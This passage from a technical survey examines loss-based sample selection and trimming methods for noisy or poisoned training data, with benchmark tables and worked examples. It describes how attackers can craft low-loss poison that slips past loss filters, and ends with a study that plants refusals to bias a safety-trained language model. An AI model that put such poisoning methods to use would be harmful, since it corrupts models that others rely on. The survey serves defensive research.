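| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 47.6% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

Co-teaching did best wherever about half the labels were wrong. With pair errors, it beat MentorNet by 14 points on CIFAR-10, its largest lead over that method, but beat ordinary training by less than three points on CIFAR-100. Loss correction did better than Co-teaching on all three datasets at 20% random errors, but it fails badly with pair errors because it depends on estimating the error rates correctly.

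Han and colleagues also plotted selection precision, the share of selected points with correct labels. On MNIST, co-teaching and MentorNet selected equally clean data when the label errors were random, but co-teaching selected cleaner data when the errors were pairwise. Co-teaching also selected cleaner data on CIFAR-10. Decoupling's selections were no cleaner than the whole training set because it does not use the loss to select points.

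The speed at which R fell usually made little difference to accuracy. In tests of nine schedules on MNIST, accuracy varied by at most about one percentage point under random errors. Under pair errors, eight schedules gave between 87.3% and 88.4%, but the ninth gave 75.6%.

### Why the exchange might help

When a single network selects a mislabeled example, training on it lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again. In co-teaching, each network trains on the examples the other selects, so if network A wrongly selects an example, training directly lowers A's loss on it only if network B selects it too. If each network wrongly selected 10% of the mislabeled examples and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would be selected by both. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because the networks share an architecture and a dataset.

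Han and colleagues also argue that the second network weakens the errors it receives, but a single training step can strengthen them. B fits image 7 worse than A does, so cross-entropy gives the image a weight of 0.88 under B and 0.70 under A. The image therefore moves B toward the wrong label more than it would have moved A. The exchange helps only if B's training on other points undoes this before B starts selecting image 7 itself. Han and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

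The benefit also shrinks as the networks become more alike. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small networks on MNIST and found that the distance between their predicted probabilities gradually shrank under co-teaching. Once two networks give every point the same loss, they select the same points, so exchanging those points has no effect.

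### Training on disagreement or on agreement

Yu and colleagues designed Co-teaching+ to keep the two networks from converging. It first removes every point in the batch for which both networks predict the same class. Each network then selects the lowest-loss points from the rest and passes them to the other to train on.

Keeping only the points on which the two networks disagree leaves much less data to learn from. If the networks agree on 90% of a batch of 128, about 13 points remain, and with a trim fraction of one half, each network trains on only six or seven. The removed points include all those that both networks classify correctly.

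On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images in 200 classes, Yu and colleagues report that Co-teaching+ reached 41.2% accuracy at 50% random errors, compared with 37.1% for co-teaching. At 45% pair errors, Co-teaching+ reached 26.5%, co-teaching 27.4%, and ordinary training 26.1%.

Another experiment used versions of CIFAR-10 in which unrelated images replaced 40% of the originals while the labels stayed the same. Ordinary training reached 56% to 63% accuracy, depending on the source of the new images. MentorNet, in which a single network selects its own data, reached 79.3% to 79.7%, and Co-teaching+, which uses two networks, reached 79.3% to 80.6%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from selecting by loss, and the second network added less than one point.

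Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, took the opposite approach. Their method, JoCoR, trains both networks on the same points and gives each point a joint loss:

(1 − λ) · (loss under A + loss under B) + λ · D

Here D measures the difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities and is zero when they are identical. JoCoR selects the points with the lowest joint loss, on the same schedule as co-teaching, and updates both networks to reduce the joint loss on those points. The argument is that two networks with different starting weights will usually agree on a correct label and are unlikely to agree on an incorrect one. This argument is weaker for pair errors, which form a pattern that both networks can learn.

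In the batch of eight, the two classification losses sum to 2.4 for image 6, 3.3 for image 7 and 4.4 for image 8, and to less for each of the others. Dropping the two images with the highest sums removes exactly the mislabeled ones, even without the agreement term.

Wei and colleagues report the following accuracies. "Similar classes" means that half the classes had 40% wrong labels, or 20% of the whole dataset.

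| Dataset and label errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 69.2% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 42.7% | 71.3% | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, random 80% | 16.2% | 26.6% | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes | 69.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 35.1% | 43.7% | 49.3% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 17.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 43.5% |
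| CIFAR-100, random 80% | 4.4% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 27.3% | 28.4% | 33.6% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues found Co-teaching+ better than co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 50% random errors, but Wei and colleagues found it 14 points worse. The teams used different networks, and Yu and colleagues ran ordinary co-teaching for 20 epochs before filtering by disagreement. The benefit of filtering by disagreement therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

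Wei and colleagues also tested JoCoR without its agreement term. Its accuracy was then close to co-teaching's, and both peaked early and then declined, as did the accuracy of a single network that selected its own low-loss points. With the agreement term, accuracy on MNIST hardly declined. This suggests that JoCoR's advantage comes mainly from making the networks agree, which slows memorization, rather than from a better way of passing points between them.

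### Restarting a single network

ITLM addresses self-reinforcing selection mistakes without a second network. In their image-classification experiments, Shen and Sanghavi reset the network to random weights after each selection and retrained it on the kept set. That set can still contain a wrong label that the old network had memorized, but the new network has to learn it from scratch. Shen and Sanghavi expected bad points to mislead a full training run less easily than a single gradient step.

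On CIFAR-10, the ITLM experiments used four rounds with early stopping, to select points before the network memorized the wrong labels, and then four rounds of full training. They set β five percentage points above the true corruption rate. The last column of the table shows how much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels ITLM recovered.

| Label errors | All data | ITLM | Clean data only | Loss recovered |
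|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic, 40% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% | 68% |
| Systematic, 30% | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% | 79% |
| Systematic, 20% | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 82% |
| Systematic, 10% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 66% |
| Random, 70% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% | 42% |
| Random, 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% | 72% |
| Random, 30% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 85% |
| Random, 10% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 75% |

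The results were less consistent on a 5% sample of MNIST, about 3,000 images. With 40% systematic errors, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 74.3% after one round of selection and to 85.0% after five. With random errors, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.18% to 91.12% at a 30% error rate and from 92.50% to 92.43% at 10%. In both cases the network was already within two points of its accuracy on clean data, so there was little to recover, and ITLM discarded some correct labels from a small dataset.

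Shen and Sanghavi also compared ITLM with published results for MentorNet on CIFAR-10. With 40% random label errors, ITLM reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for MentorNet using a fixed rule and no checked labels, and 88.7% for MentorNet using 5,000 checked labels. With 80% errors, the figures were 42.2%, 28.3% and 46.3%. MentorNet therefore did much better with checked labels than with its fixed rule. MentorNet also used a stronger network than ITLM, with 96% accuracy on clean data compared with 92.4%.

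### Keeping the images and dropping the labels

All these methods ignore a mislabeled picture completely, although only its label is wrong. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, instead treat suspected points as unlabeled data. After a few epochs of ordinary training, each epoch goes as follows:

1. For each network, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the losses of all the training points. Compute the probability w that each point belongs to the component with the lower mean.
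2. Points with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose them. Each network trains on the division made from the other network's losses.
3. For a labeled point, the training target is w times the recorded label plus (1 − w) times the network's own prediction. For an unlabeled point, it is the average of both networks' predictions.
4. Make the targets more decisive by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. Then blend random pairs of images, along with their targets, and train on the blends.

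Suppose the lower component contains 60% of the points, with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the upper one has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A point with a loss of 0.8 then has a w of 0.59 and keeps its label. At a loss of 0.9, w is only 0.21. The user need not supply the corruption rate, because the mixture determines how many labels to drop. But this works only if the losses form two groups and wrong labels make up most of the upper one.

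Systematic label errors can prevent the losses from separating into groups. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels changed to similar classes, the network fitted the errors during the first ten epochs, leaving most losses near zero. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalize confident predictions during these epochs, which spreads the losses out.

The DivideMix paper reports substantial improvements over earlier methods on several benchmarks. DivideMix also blends images and supplies new labels guessed by the networks, so these gains cannot be credited to loss-based selection alone. The guessed labels also give the networks another way to reinforce their own mistakes. Robust LR, a later method described in the survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), therefore estimates how far to trust each guess.

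### Human and web labels

Selection by loss has helped less with real label errors than with artificial ones. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites, in 14 classes, with automatically generated labels. On this dataset, Wei and colleagues obtained accuracies at the end of training of 64.7% with ordinary training, 68.5% with co-teaching, 69.8% with JoCoR and 58.8% with Co-teaching+. JoCoR improved on ordinary training by about five points, compared with 37 points on CIFAR-10 with 50% random errors.

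Even this gain overstates the benefit of selection. If each method stops at the epoch with the best accuracy on a clean validation set, ordinary training reaches 67.2% and JoCoR 70.3%, so the gain falls to about three points. Early stopping provides part of the same protection with one network and no estimate of the corruption rate.

A 2023 study of robust loss functions by Ou and Zhang gives indirect evidence on human errors. These losses weight each point according to the probability the model assigns to its recorded label, which also determines the point's rank in small-loss selection. On CIFAR-10 with random errors, one such loss, mean absolute error, gave correct labels more than three times the average weight of wrong ones at every error rate tested. With labels from human annotators, the ratio was only 1.3. Human errors are therefore probably also harder than random ones to identify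 by loss.

A version of this loss adjusted for many classes beat ordinary cross-entropy by less than two points on WebVision, a collection of web images with unreliable labels. The comparison used single runs on subsets of 50 to 400 classes.

### What pretrained features change

Co-teaching relies on two networks making different mistakes. If both use the same fixed pretrained model and train only a small classifier on top, most of their computation is identical, so they can differ less. Pretraining may still help by making the classes easier to separate, but Li and Wang's 2026 tests on skin lesions show that this doesn't guarantee a usable gap in loss or good results on rare classes.

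The same tests suggest that DivideMix's division would work poorly on fixed features. Li and Wang measured losses with 40% errors between similar classes. If their losses for correct and wrong labels were each normally distributed and the mixture fitted them exactly, a threshold of 0.5 would keep about 89% of the correct labels and 69% of the wrong ones, raising the share of correct labels only from 60% to 66%. Real losses are not exactly normal, and a stricter threshold would give cleaner data but keep less of it.

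These 2026 results show that the leads reported between 2018 and 2020 may not carry over to pretrained models. The results concern artificial label errors in medical image data, so they do not establish how small-loss methods now rank on human or web labels. Anyone using these methods with fixed features should compare them with ordinary training, class by class, on a set of checked labels.

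## How much to discard, and what is lost with it

Co-teaching, TRIM and ITLM all require the user to set the trim fraction. The best value depends on the corruption rate, which the user rarely knows, and on how well the losses separate corrupted points from clean ones.

### The corruption rate after trimming

Suppose a method keeps a share p_b of the bad points and a share p_c of the clean ones. The corruption rate of the kept set is then

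ε′ = εp_b / (εp_b + (1 − ε)p_c)

Trimming therefore multiplies the ratio of bad to clean points by p_b/p_c. Discarding more data makes the kept set cleaner only if it removes a larger share of the bad points than of the clean ones. The table shows this for 1,000 points, 200 of them bad.

| Case | Clean points kept | Bad points kept | Trim fraction | Corruption rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
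| Good separation | 760 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 23% | 1.3% |
| No separation | 616 of 800 | 154 of 200 | 23% | 20% |
| Separation only among the lowest losses | 320 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 67% | 3.0% |

In the last case the method removes as many bad points as in the first, but it discards 480 clean points instead of 40. Even if those 480 were typical of the clean data, the sampling error would be about 1.6 times that of a fit to all 800 clean points. Li and Wang's test on skin lesions with 40% random label errors also lost many clean points. The points with the lowest losses were fairly clean, but keeping only those points meant discarding more than a third of the correct labels.

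Trimming can also make the data worse if the bad points have lower losses than the clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi, for example, trained an image generator on a mixture of 60% handwritten digits and 40% pictures of clothing. ITLM was supposed to keep the digits, but by the fifth round it was keeping the clothing and filtering out digits.

### Trimming calibration data

*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) makes this argument precise for a different use of trimming. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction. To get 90% intervals, it measures the model's errors on a held-out calibration set and chooses a width that covers about 90% of them. Bad calibration points make the width wrong, so users often discard points that look anomalous. Wang starts from the fact that the remaining points follow the distribution of data that passes the filter, which generally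 differs from the clean distribution.

Part of the difference comes from the remaining corruption, which the formula for ε′ gives, and the rest comes from the clean points that the filter removes. For example, if a filter keeps the 90% of clean points with the smallest errors, intervals meant to cover 90% of new clean points cover only 81%. Wang shows that this distortion equals the covariance between passing the filter and having an error below a given size, divided by p_c. There is no distortion if those two events are independent.

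Wang simulated calibration sets in which 20% of the points were bad.

| Filter | Clean points kept | Bad points kept | Corruption rate afterwards | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% | 87.1% |
| Loose | 99.0% | 0.026% | 0.006% | 89.5% |
| Strict | 94.9% | 0.003% | 0.0007% | 88.6% |
| Strict, bad points resemble clean ones | 94.2% | 94.3% | 20.0% | 87.5% |

The strict filter did worse than the loose one even though it let through fewer bad points. The loose filter had already removed almost all of them, so the stricter cutoff mainly removed clean points with extreme inputs, where errors tend to be large.

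In a test with real US census records, Wang treated records from California as clean data and mixed in records from Texas, New York and Florida as corruption. Three common filters kept about 95% of both the clean and the corrupt records, so a corruption rate of 20% stayed between 19.97% and 20.06%. Coverage was already close to 90% without a filter, so filtering could have improved it only slightly.

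These results concern calibration data, not training data. Wang fixes the filter and its cutoff in advance and assumes that the corruption does not depend on them. In select-and-refit training, the losses depend on the current model, so p_b and p_c change from round to round. The formula for ε′ still holds in each round because it only counts points, but the coverage theorems do not apply.

Wang's filters also use only the inputs, so they cannot detect a wrong label on an ordinary input. Filtering by loss can, because the loss also depends on the response (here, the label), but Wang warns that filters that depend on the response can severely distort clean data.

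### When the fraction is wrong

If a fraction ε of the training data is corrupted and trimming discards a smaller fraction β, the corruption rate in the remaining data is at least (ε − β)/(1 − β). When β is larger than ε, trimming must discard some clean points.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger measured the effect of assuming too little or too much poisoning in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. Their attack, Flip, takes records with responses near one end of the permitted range and moves those responses to the other end. They added four poisoned points for every 100 clean ones to the warfarin, loan and house-price datasets, so ε was 3.8%. They ran TRIM with assumed values of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. The average test error was lowest at the true value of four and rose on both sides of it.

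Shen and Sanghavi tested only trim fractions larger than the true corruption rate. The table shows ITLM's accuracy on their 5% sample of MNIST when β was 5, 10 or 15 percentage points too large.

| Label errors | All data | 5 points too high | 10 points too high | 15 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic, 40% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| Systematic, 30% | 80.7% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 88.0% |
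| Systematic, 20% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Systematic, 10% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Random, 70% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| Random, 50% | 88.6% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Random, 30% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Random, 10% | 92.5% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 90.3% |

Shen and Sanghavi conclude that ITLM is not very sensitive to the fraction, especially when most of the data is clean. That is fair when the fraction is off by five percentage points, but when it was off by 15, ITLM did worse than ordinary training on all the data in six of the eight settings. The damage was greatest with 70% random errors, where 15 points equaled half of the clean data, compared with a sixth when 10% of the data had errors.

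Discarding more did not reliably make the kept set cleaner. When 30% of the image generator's training data was clothing, digits made up 97.0% of the kept images with β set five points too high, but 83.3% at ten points and 78.1% at 15. Each round retrained the network on fewer images, which probably made the ranking worse. With a fixed ranking, a stricter cutoff would normally make the kept set cleaner. When only 10% or 20% of the images were clothing, the kept set was about 98% digits or better at every setting.

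### Ways to set the fraction

Müller and colleagues' remedy is iTrim, which runs TRIM with increasing assumed poison shares and compares the training losses. While poison remains, each increase removes points with very large residuals and the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, the loss falls only slowly, so the curve bends near the true share. iTrim chooses the first share at which the loss is within 0.001 of its previous value, with all variables scaled from 0 to 1.

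Suppose the losses are 0.030, 0.015, 0.002 and 0.0018 at assumed poisoning rates of 0%, 2%, 4% and 6%. The loss first changes by less than 0.001 between 4% and 6%, so iTrim chooses 6%, even though the loss had already levelled off at 4%. The rule therefore tends to discard slightly too much, and it discards some points even from clean data.

Müller and colleagues tested iTrim on 26 datasets with seven types of regression model. iTrim consistently gave a lower average test error than TRIM with a fixed assumption that 14% of the data was poisoned, mainly when the true share was far lower. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of the seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back down to 8.51.

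Flip is an easy attack for this method because it moves responses as far as the range allows. In the main tests, neighboring candidates were 2.8 percentage points apart. Removing that share of the data, if each removed point has residual r, lowers the average loss by roughly 0.027r², which is less than 0.001 when r is below about 0.19. An attacker could therefore hide the bend by keeping the distance between each poisoned response and the model's prediction below about a fifth of the permitted range.

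Fitting a mixture model to the losses, as DivideMix does, avoids the repeated runs but requires the losses to form two groups. An attacker can add a few points with very large losses. The higher-loss component may then fit only those points, and the method would treat poison with moderately high loss as clean.

Another approach is to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label and calculate the corruption rate from that. Many such estimates need anchor points, inputs that almost certainly belong to one class. For example, if an image is certainly a truck, the probability that a well-fitted network gives to "automobile" estimates how often trucks receive that label. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* reports that the lack of reliable anchor points in real datasets led to unsatisfactory results. An attacker who mislabels only unusual trucks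 would barely change this estimate.

Shen and Sanghavi suggest using cross-validation to compare several fractions to discard and choose the one that gives the best results on held-out data. The held-out labels also contain errors, but the comparison can still work if these are random. If 40% of the labels in ten classes are wrong at random, a perfect classifier matches 60% of the recorded labels and one with 80% accuracy matches about 49%. Poisoned validation data can make a model that has learned the poison score higher, which is why Müller and colleagues reject this approach.

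Using uncorrected validation data to decide when to stop training can also lower accuracy, as it did in the medical benchmark. On tissue images with half the labels wrong, ordinary training lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with stopping at the best epoch. Co-teaching lost 5.1 points with random label errors, and JoCoR lost 10.3 with input-dependent ones.

Checking a random sample of labels by hand gives the most direct estimate of the corruption rate, but small samples are imprecise. If 30 of 200 checked labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 20%. With 1,000 checked labels and the same share of errors, it runs from about 13% to 17%. The checked points can also serve as a validation set for comparing discard fractions. An attacker can defeat the check by using poison that looks correct to reviewers or by getting poison into the checked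 set.

Cleaning a noisy validation set by loss is a poor substitute for checking its labels. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with FR-Train, which relies on a trusted validation set. The data came from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants labeled by whether they reoffended. FR-Train's accuracy fell from 62.0% with a clean validation set to 50.2% when 10% of the validation labels were wrong. Cleaning that set with ITLM raised accuracy only to 53.1%. The last two figures each varied by more than three points between runs, so even this small improvement is uncertain.

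### Rare groups and difficult examples

High-loss points include correct examples that are rare or unusual, and a method that ranks by loss discards these along with the errors. Roh and colleagues divided the COMPAS data into four groups by gender and recorded label. The smallest group had the highest loss at every stage of training, so trimming would remove its members most often.

They flipped 10% of the training labels, choosing the flips to do as much damage as possible, and gave ITLM the correct trim fraction. To measure unfairness, they compared the share of each gender predicted to reoffend with the share of everyone predicted to reoffend, separately for each true label. The gap in the table is the largest of these differences. The last three rows add one or both parts of their remedy. Quotas limit each gender's share of the kept points within each label, and weights make an underrepresented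 group count for its full target share in training.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 50.3% | 0.123 |
| ITLM | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| ITLM with quotas | 53.1% | 0.152 |
| ITLM with weights | 52.0% | 0.110 |
| ITLM with quotas and weights | 52.1% | 0.044 |

ITLM improved accuracy but widened the gap. Quotas alone did not help, so changing which points the method kept was not enough. The full remedy reduced the gap by more than two thirds but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

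Trimming sometimes makes groups more equal. ITLM reduced the gap between groups from 0.557 to 0.424 on synthetic data, and from 0.668 to 0.573 on COMPAS when the attacker flipped labels in only one group. In the COMPAS case, the wrong labels were a source of the inequality, so removing some of them reduced it.

In classification, the groups at risk are often rare classes. In Li and Wang's experiment, co-teaching lost three of them completely. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) also finds that selection by loss works poorly when some classes are rare, and *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) argues for a separate cutoff for each class.

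*Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) sets a separate cutoff for each class by fitting a two-part mixture to that class's losses. The medical benchmark also proposes class-specific cutoffs and reports better results on data with real labeling errors. Its method also changes two other parts of training, so the improvement may not come from the cutoffs.

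Ranking within classes still requires knowing the corruption rate, which can differ greatly between classes. Suppose a common class has 10,000 images and a rare one has 100. If 1% of the common images receive the rare label, half of the images with that label are mislabeled, although the overall corruption rate is only about 1%. Discarding 1% of each class would remove just two of the 200 images labeled as rare. Fitting a separate mixture to each class's losses can in principle find the higher rate, but the rare class provides only 200 losses to fit.

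Separate cutoffs also don't protect unusual examples within a class, such as a truck photographed from below. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) describes a method called CNLCU that keeps some high-loss points to protect correctly labeled examples in rare classes, though some of the points it keeps will be mislabeled.

Discarding the same share of each class to protect small groups can also protect poisoned data. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 clean images each, and an attacker adds 30 poisoned images, all labeled as the same class. Discarding the 5% of all images with the highest losses removes about 51, which is enough to remove all the poisoned images if their losses are the highest. Discarding 5% within each class removes only six or seven images from the attacked class, so at least 23 poisoned images remain.

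## Poisoned points placed to have low loss

An attacker who expects the defender to discard high-loss points can plant low-loss points instead. The attacks in the 2018 tests of TRIM did not do this, because they were designed against an undefended model. Trimming keeps low-loss poison in the training set, and the harm it can do depends on why its loss is low.

### Three reasons for a low loss

A poisoned point can have a low loss because it lies close to the clean model, because it has pulled the fitted model towards itself, or because it is one of many poisoned points that are consistent with a second model and together pull the fitted model towards it.

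A small regression example shows how these cases differ. The 900 clean points follow a line through the origin, with noise of standard deviation 1 and inputs whose average square is 1. The attacker adds points that lie exactly 1 above the least-squares line fitted to all the data, including the added points. Each added point has a loss of 1, and about a third of the clean points have a higher loss.

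In a least-squares fit, the products of input and residual sum to zero over all points. Ignoring chance variation in the noise, the clean points contribute −900 times the shift in the slope to this sum, so the shift is the sum of the bad points' inputs divided by 900.

| Bad points | Shift in the slope | Loss under the fitted model | Loss under the clean model | Loss after a refit without that one point |
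|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at x = 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 at x = 100 | 0.11 | 1 | 147 | 147 |
| 100 at x = 10 | 1.11 | 1 | 147 | 1.0 |

The points at x = 1 are close to the clean model, so their loss is low under any reasonable fit. The single point at x = 100 has a low loss only because the model was fitted to it. Refitting without that point reveals it by its high loss, and the same test would have revealed the bad point at (10, 0) in the five-point example.

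Leaving out one of the 100 points at x = 10 doesn't reveal that it is poisoned, because the other 99 keep the fitted line where it is. All 100 would have high loss under the clean model, but the defender doesn't have that model. The attack that defeated TORRENT-FC by corrupting a quarter of the responses also worked this way.

### A point's loss limits its pull

A point close to the clean model is hard to detect, but it also has little effect. For a linear model with squared loss ℓ, the gradient at a point with input x has length 2√ℓ · ‖x‖. If the kept set contains m bad points, none with a loss above τ or an input longer than R, their total pull on the parameters is at most

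2m · √τ · R

An attacker who has to keep the loss below τ can still increase R by using extreme inputs, or increase m by planting more points. In the table, moving 100 points from x = 1 to x = 10 multiplies the shift by ten without changing their loss under the fitted model.

Poisoning more points may take an attacker little extra effort, for example when the training data comes from networked sensors. Only a few suppliers make such devices, so an attacker who finds one vulnerability can compromise many of them almost as easily as one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who give this example, argue that such an attacker will often prefer to poison more points by smaller amounts.

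The relation between a point's loss and its pull on the model depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, a point's weight in the gradient (one minus the probability the model gives its recorded label) is about 0.9 at a loss of 2.3 and about 0.1 at a loss of 0.1, so a low-loss point has little pull.

The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. When the loss is positive, the length of its gradient depends on the length of the input but not on the size of the loss. A poisoned point that falls just short of the margin therefore has almost no loss, but contributes as large a gradient as a badly misclassified point with an input of the same length. Only the size of the inputs and the number of poisoned points then limit the harm.

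### Trimming a mean

Estimating a mean is a regression in which every input equals 1, so it shows what low-loss poison can do without any leverage. In this example, the clean values are standard normal, with a true mean of 0, and the attacker places 10% of all the points at 1.7. In each round, the defender drops the 10% of points farthest from the current mean and averages the rest. The sample is large enough to ignore chance variation.

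The mean of all the data is 0.17. The bad points are 1.53 away from it, and the nearest 90% of the data lie within 1.62, so the first round of trimming keeps every bad point and drops only clean ones. The mean rises to 0.25 and then 0.27, and settles near 0.28. By then the kept points run from −1.37 to 1.94, so trimming has removed the lowest 8.5% of the clean points and the highest 2.6%.

Of the 0.28 error, 0.19 arises because the bad points now make up a ninth of the kept data instead of a tenth of all the data. The other 0.09 comes from the lopsided removal of clean points.

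Starting from the true mean doesn't help. The cutoff then falls exactly at 1.7, the kept set has room for about 80% of the bad points, and the rounds again end at 0.28. Searching for the exact minimum of the trimmed loss doesn't help either, because the set that the rounds reach has a lower average squared distance from the mean (0.80) than the set of exactly the clean points (1.00).

The median of the same data is 0.14, which is close to the error of about 0.125 that an attacker can force on any method by changing 10% of the data.

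The next table moves the bad group to other positions.

| Position of the bad group | Plain mean | Mean after trimming | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

An attacker can make the plain mean arbitrarily wrong, but a single group of poisoned points of this size can't push the trimmed mean further than about 0.33. Within that limit, trimming can still do worse than no defense, and here it does so wherever the group is placed between 0 and about 2.

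Discarding more data changes the attacker's best position but doesn't solve the problem. With 20% trimmed per round, the poisoned group at 1.7 is removed entirely and the mean returns to 0. If the attacker expects this and puts the group at 1.2, the plain mean is 0.12 and the trimmed mean ends at 0.30.

The first row of the table resembles the stealthy attack on regression by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. Their measure of detection risk is lowest when the poisoned points all lie one residual standard deviation above the clean model, or all lie the same distance below it. A point exactly on the clean model would be even harder to detect, but it would not move the model. They found that TRIM often did worse than no defense against this attack. The mean example would lead us to expect this, although TRIM's high trim fraction in those tests probably also contributed.

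The median does well here because it discards no points and each point has the same limited influence, however far away it is. Regression has no equally simple substitute. Huber regression is still vulnerable to extreme inputs, and it performed poorly on three of the four real datasets in the same tests.

### Poison that passes a loss filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned points to get past filters, including one based on loss. With the loss-based filter, the defender does a single round of selection and refitting, training a linear support vector machine on all the data, discarding the 5% of each class with the highest loss, and training again.

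The attacker adds poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, so ε is at most 2.9%, which is safely below the trim fraction. The attacker also has the clean and test data and knows the full training procedure.

In two of their three attacks, the attacker first chooses a model that makes many errors on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that has a low loss under that model and would lead the defender to learn it. If the attack works, the trained model ends up close to the chosen one, and the poison's loss is too low for the loss filter to reject it.

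The poisoned points also sit close together, so a model that fits one of them has low loss on the others too. Koh and colleagues prove that bunching the points does not weaken the attack if the filter accepts a fixed, convex region of inputs for each class. In that case, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that more varied poison could.

They tested the main attacks against five filters, one at a time, including the loss filter and filters on the distance to the class average and to the nearest neighbors. The table gives the error under whichever filter worked best for the defender, so the error with the loss filter was at least this high. For the ten-digit task, the table compares only the loss filter and a distance filter.

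| Task | Clean training points | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, spam or legitimate mail | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Photographs of dogs or fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

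On the Enron data, about 124 planted messages raised the error by almost 21 percentage points, even though the filter discarded more than 200 messages. An earlier attack that did not limit the poison's loss reached only 10.0% error against the loss filter, so the filter does stop high-loss poison.

The loss function allows so few points to do so much harm. If training minimized the number of errors directly, 124 poisoned messages could cause at most 124 additional errors on the clean training messages, or about 3%, because a model that made more than that to fit the poison would have more errors in total. With the hinge loss, one badly misclassified point can add as much loss as many mildly misclassified ones, so minimizing the total loss may mean making many small errors to avoid a few large ones. Minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard, and Koh and colleagues warn that replacing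 the hinge loss with a bounded loss would create local minima that an attacker could exploit.

Two of the tasks resisted the attack, which suggests that its success depends as much on the data as on the filter. Koh and colleagues speculate that the Enron and IMDB data are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are less linearly separable.

The loss filter was much more effective when the attacker was wrong about the defender's training procedure. In one test the defender made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of finding the exact minimum, and in another the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

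Hinge loss and logistic loss rank points differently, which may be part of the reason in the logistic case. A poisoned point exactly on the margin has a hinge loss of zero, the same as the best-fitted clean points. Its logistic loss is 0.31, compared with 0.05 for a clean point three times as far from the boundary.

Keeping the loss function secret is still not a dependable defense. Koh and colleagues conclude that an attacker should allow for error by giving the poison a lower loss than seems necessary. When they varied the strength of the defender's penalty on large weights, the attack with a fixed, cautious loss limit at first became more effective against the loss filter, while the other two attacks became less effective.

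Koh and colleagues ran the loss filter only once, whereas trimmed-loss methods such as TRIM and ITLM repeat the selection. They did not test further rounds, which would probably not remove the poison because they would start from a model that already fits it. They also attacked only linear models, where the attacker can predict which model minimizes the training loss. The result of training a neural network is harder to predict because it can depend on the random starting weights.

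### Poison that the model already fits

A pretrained model can give planted examples a low loss before it trains on them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports an attack that plants refusals in the training data to bias a safety-trained language model. In a test of loss filtering, the model trained for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half at random.

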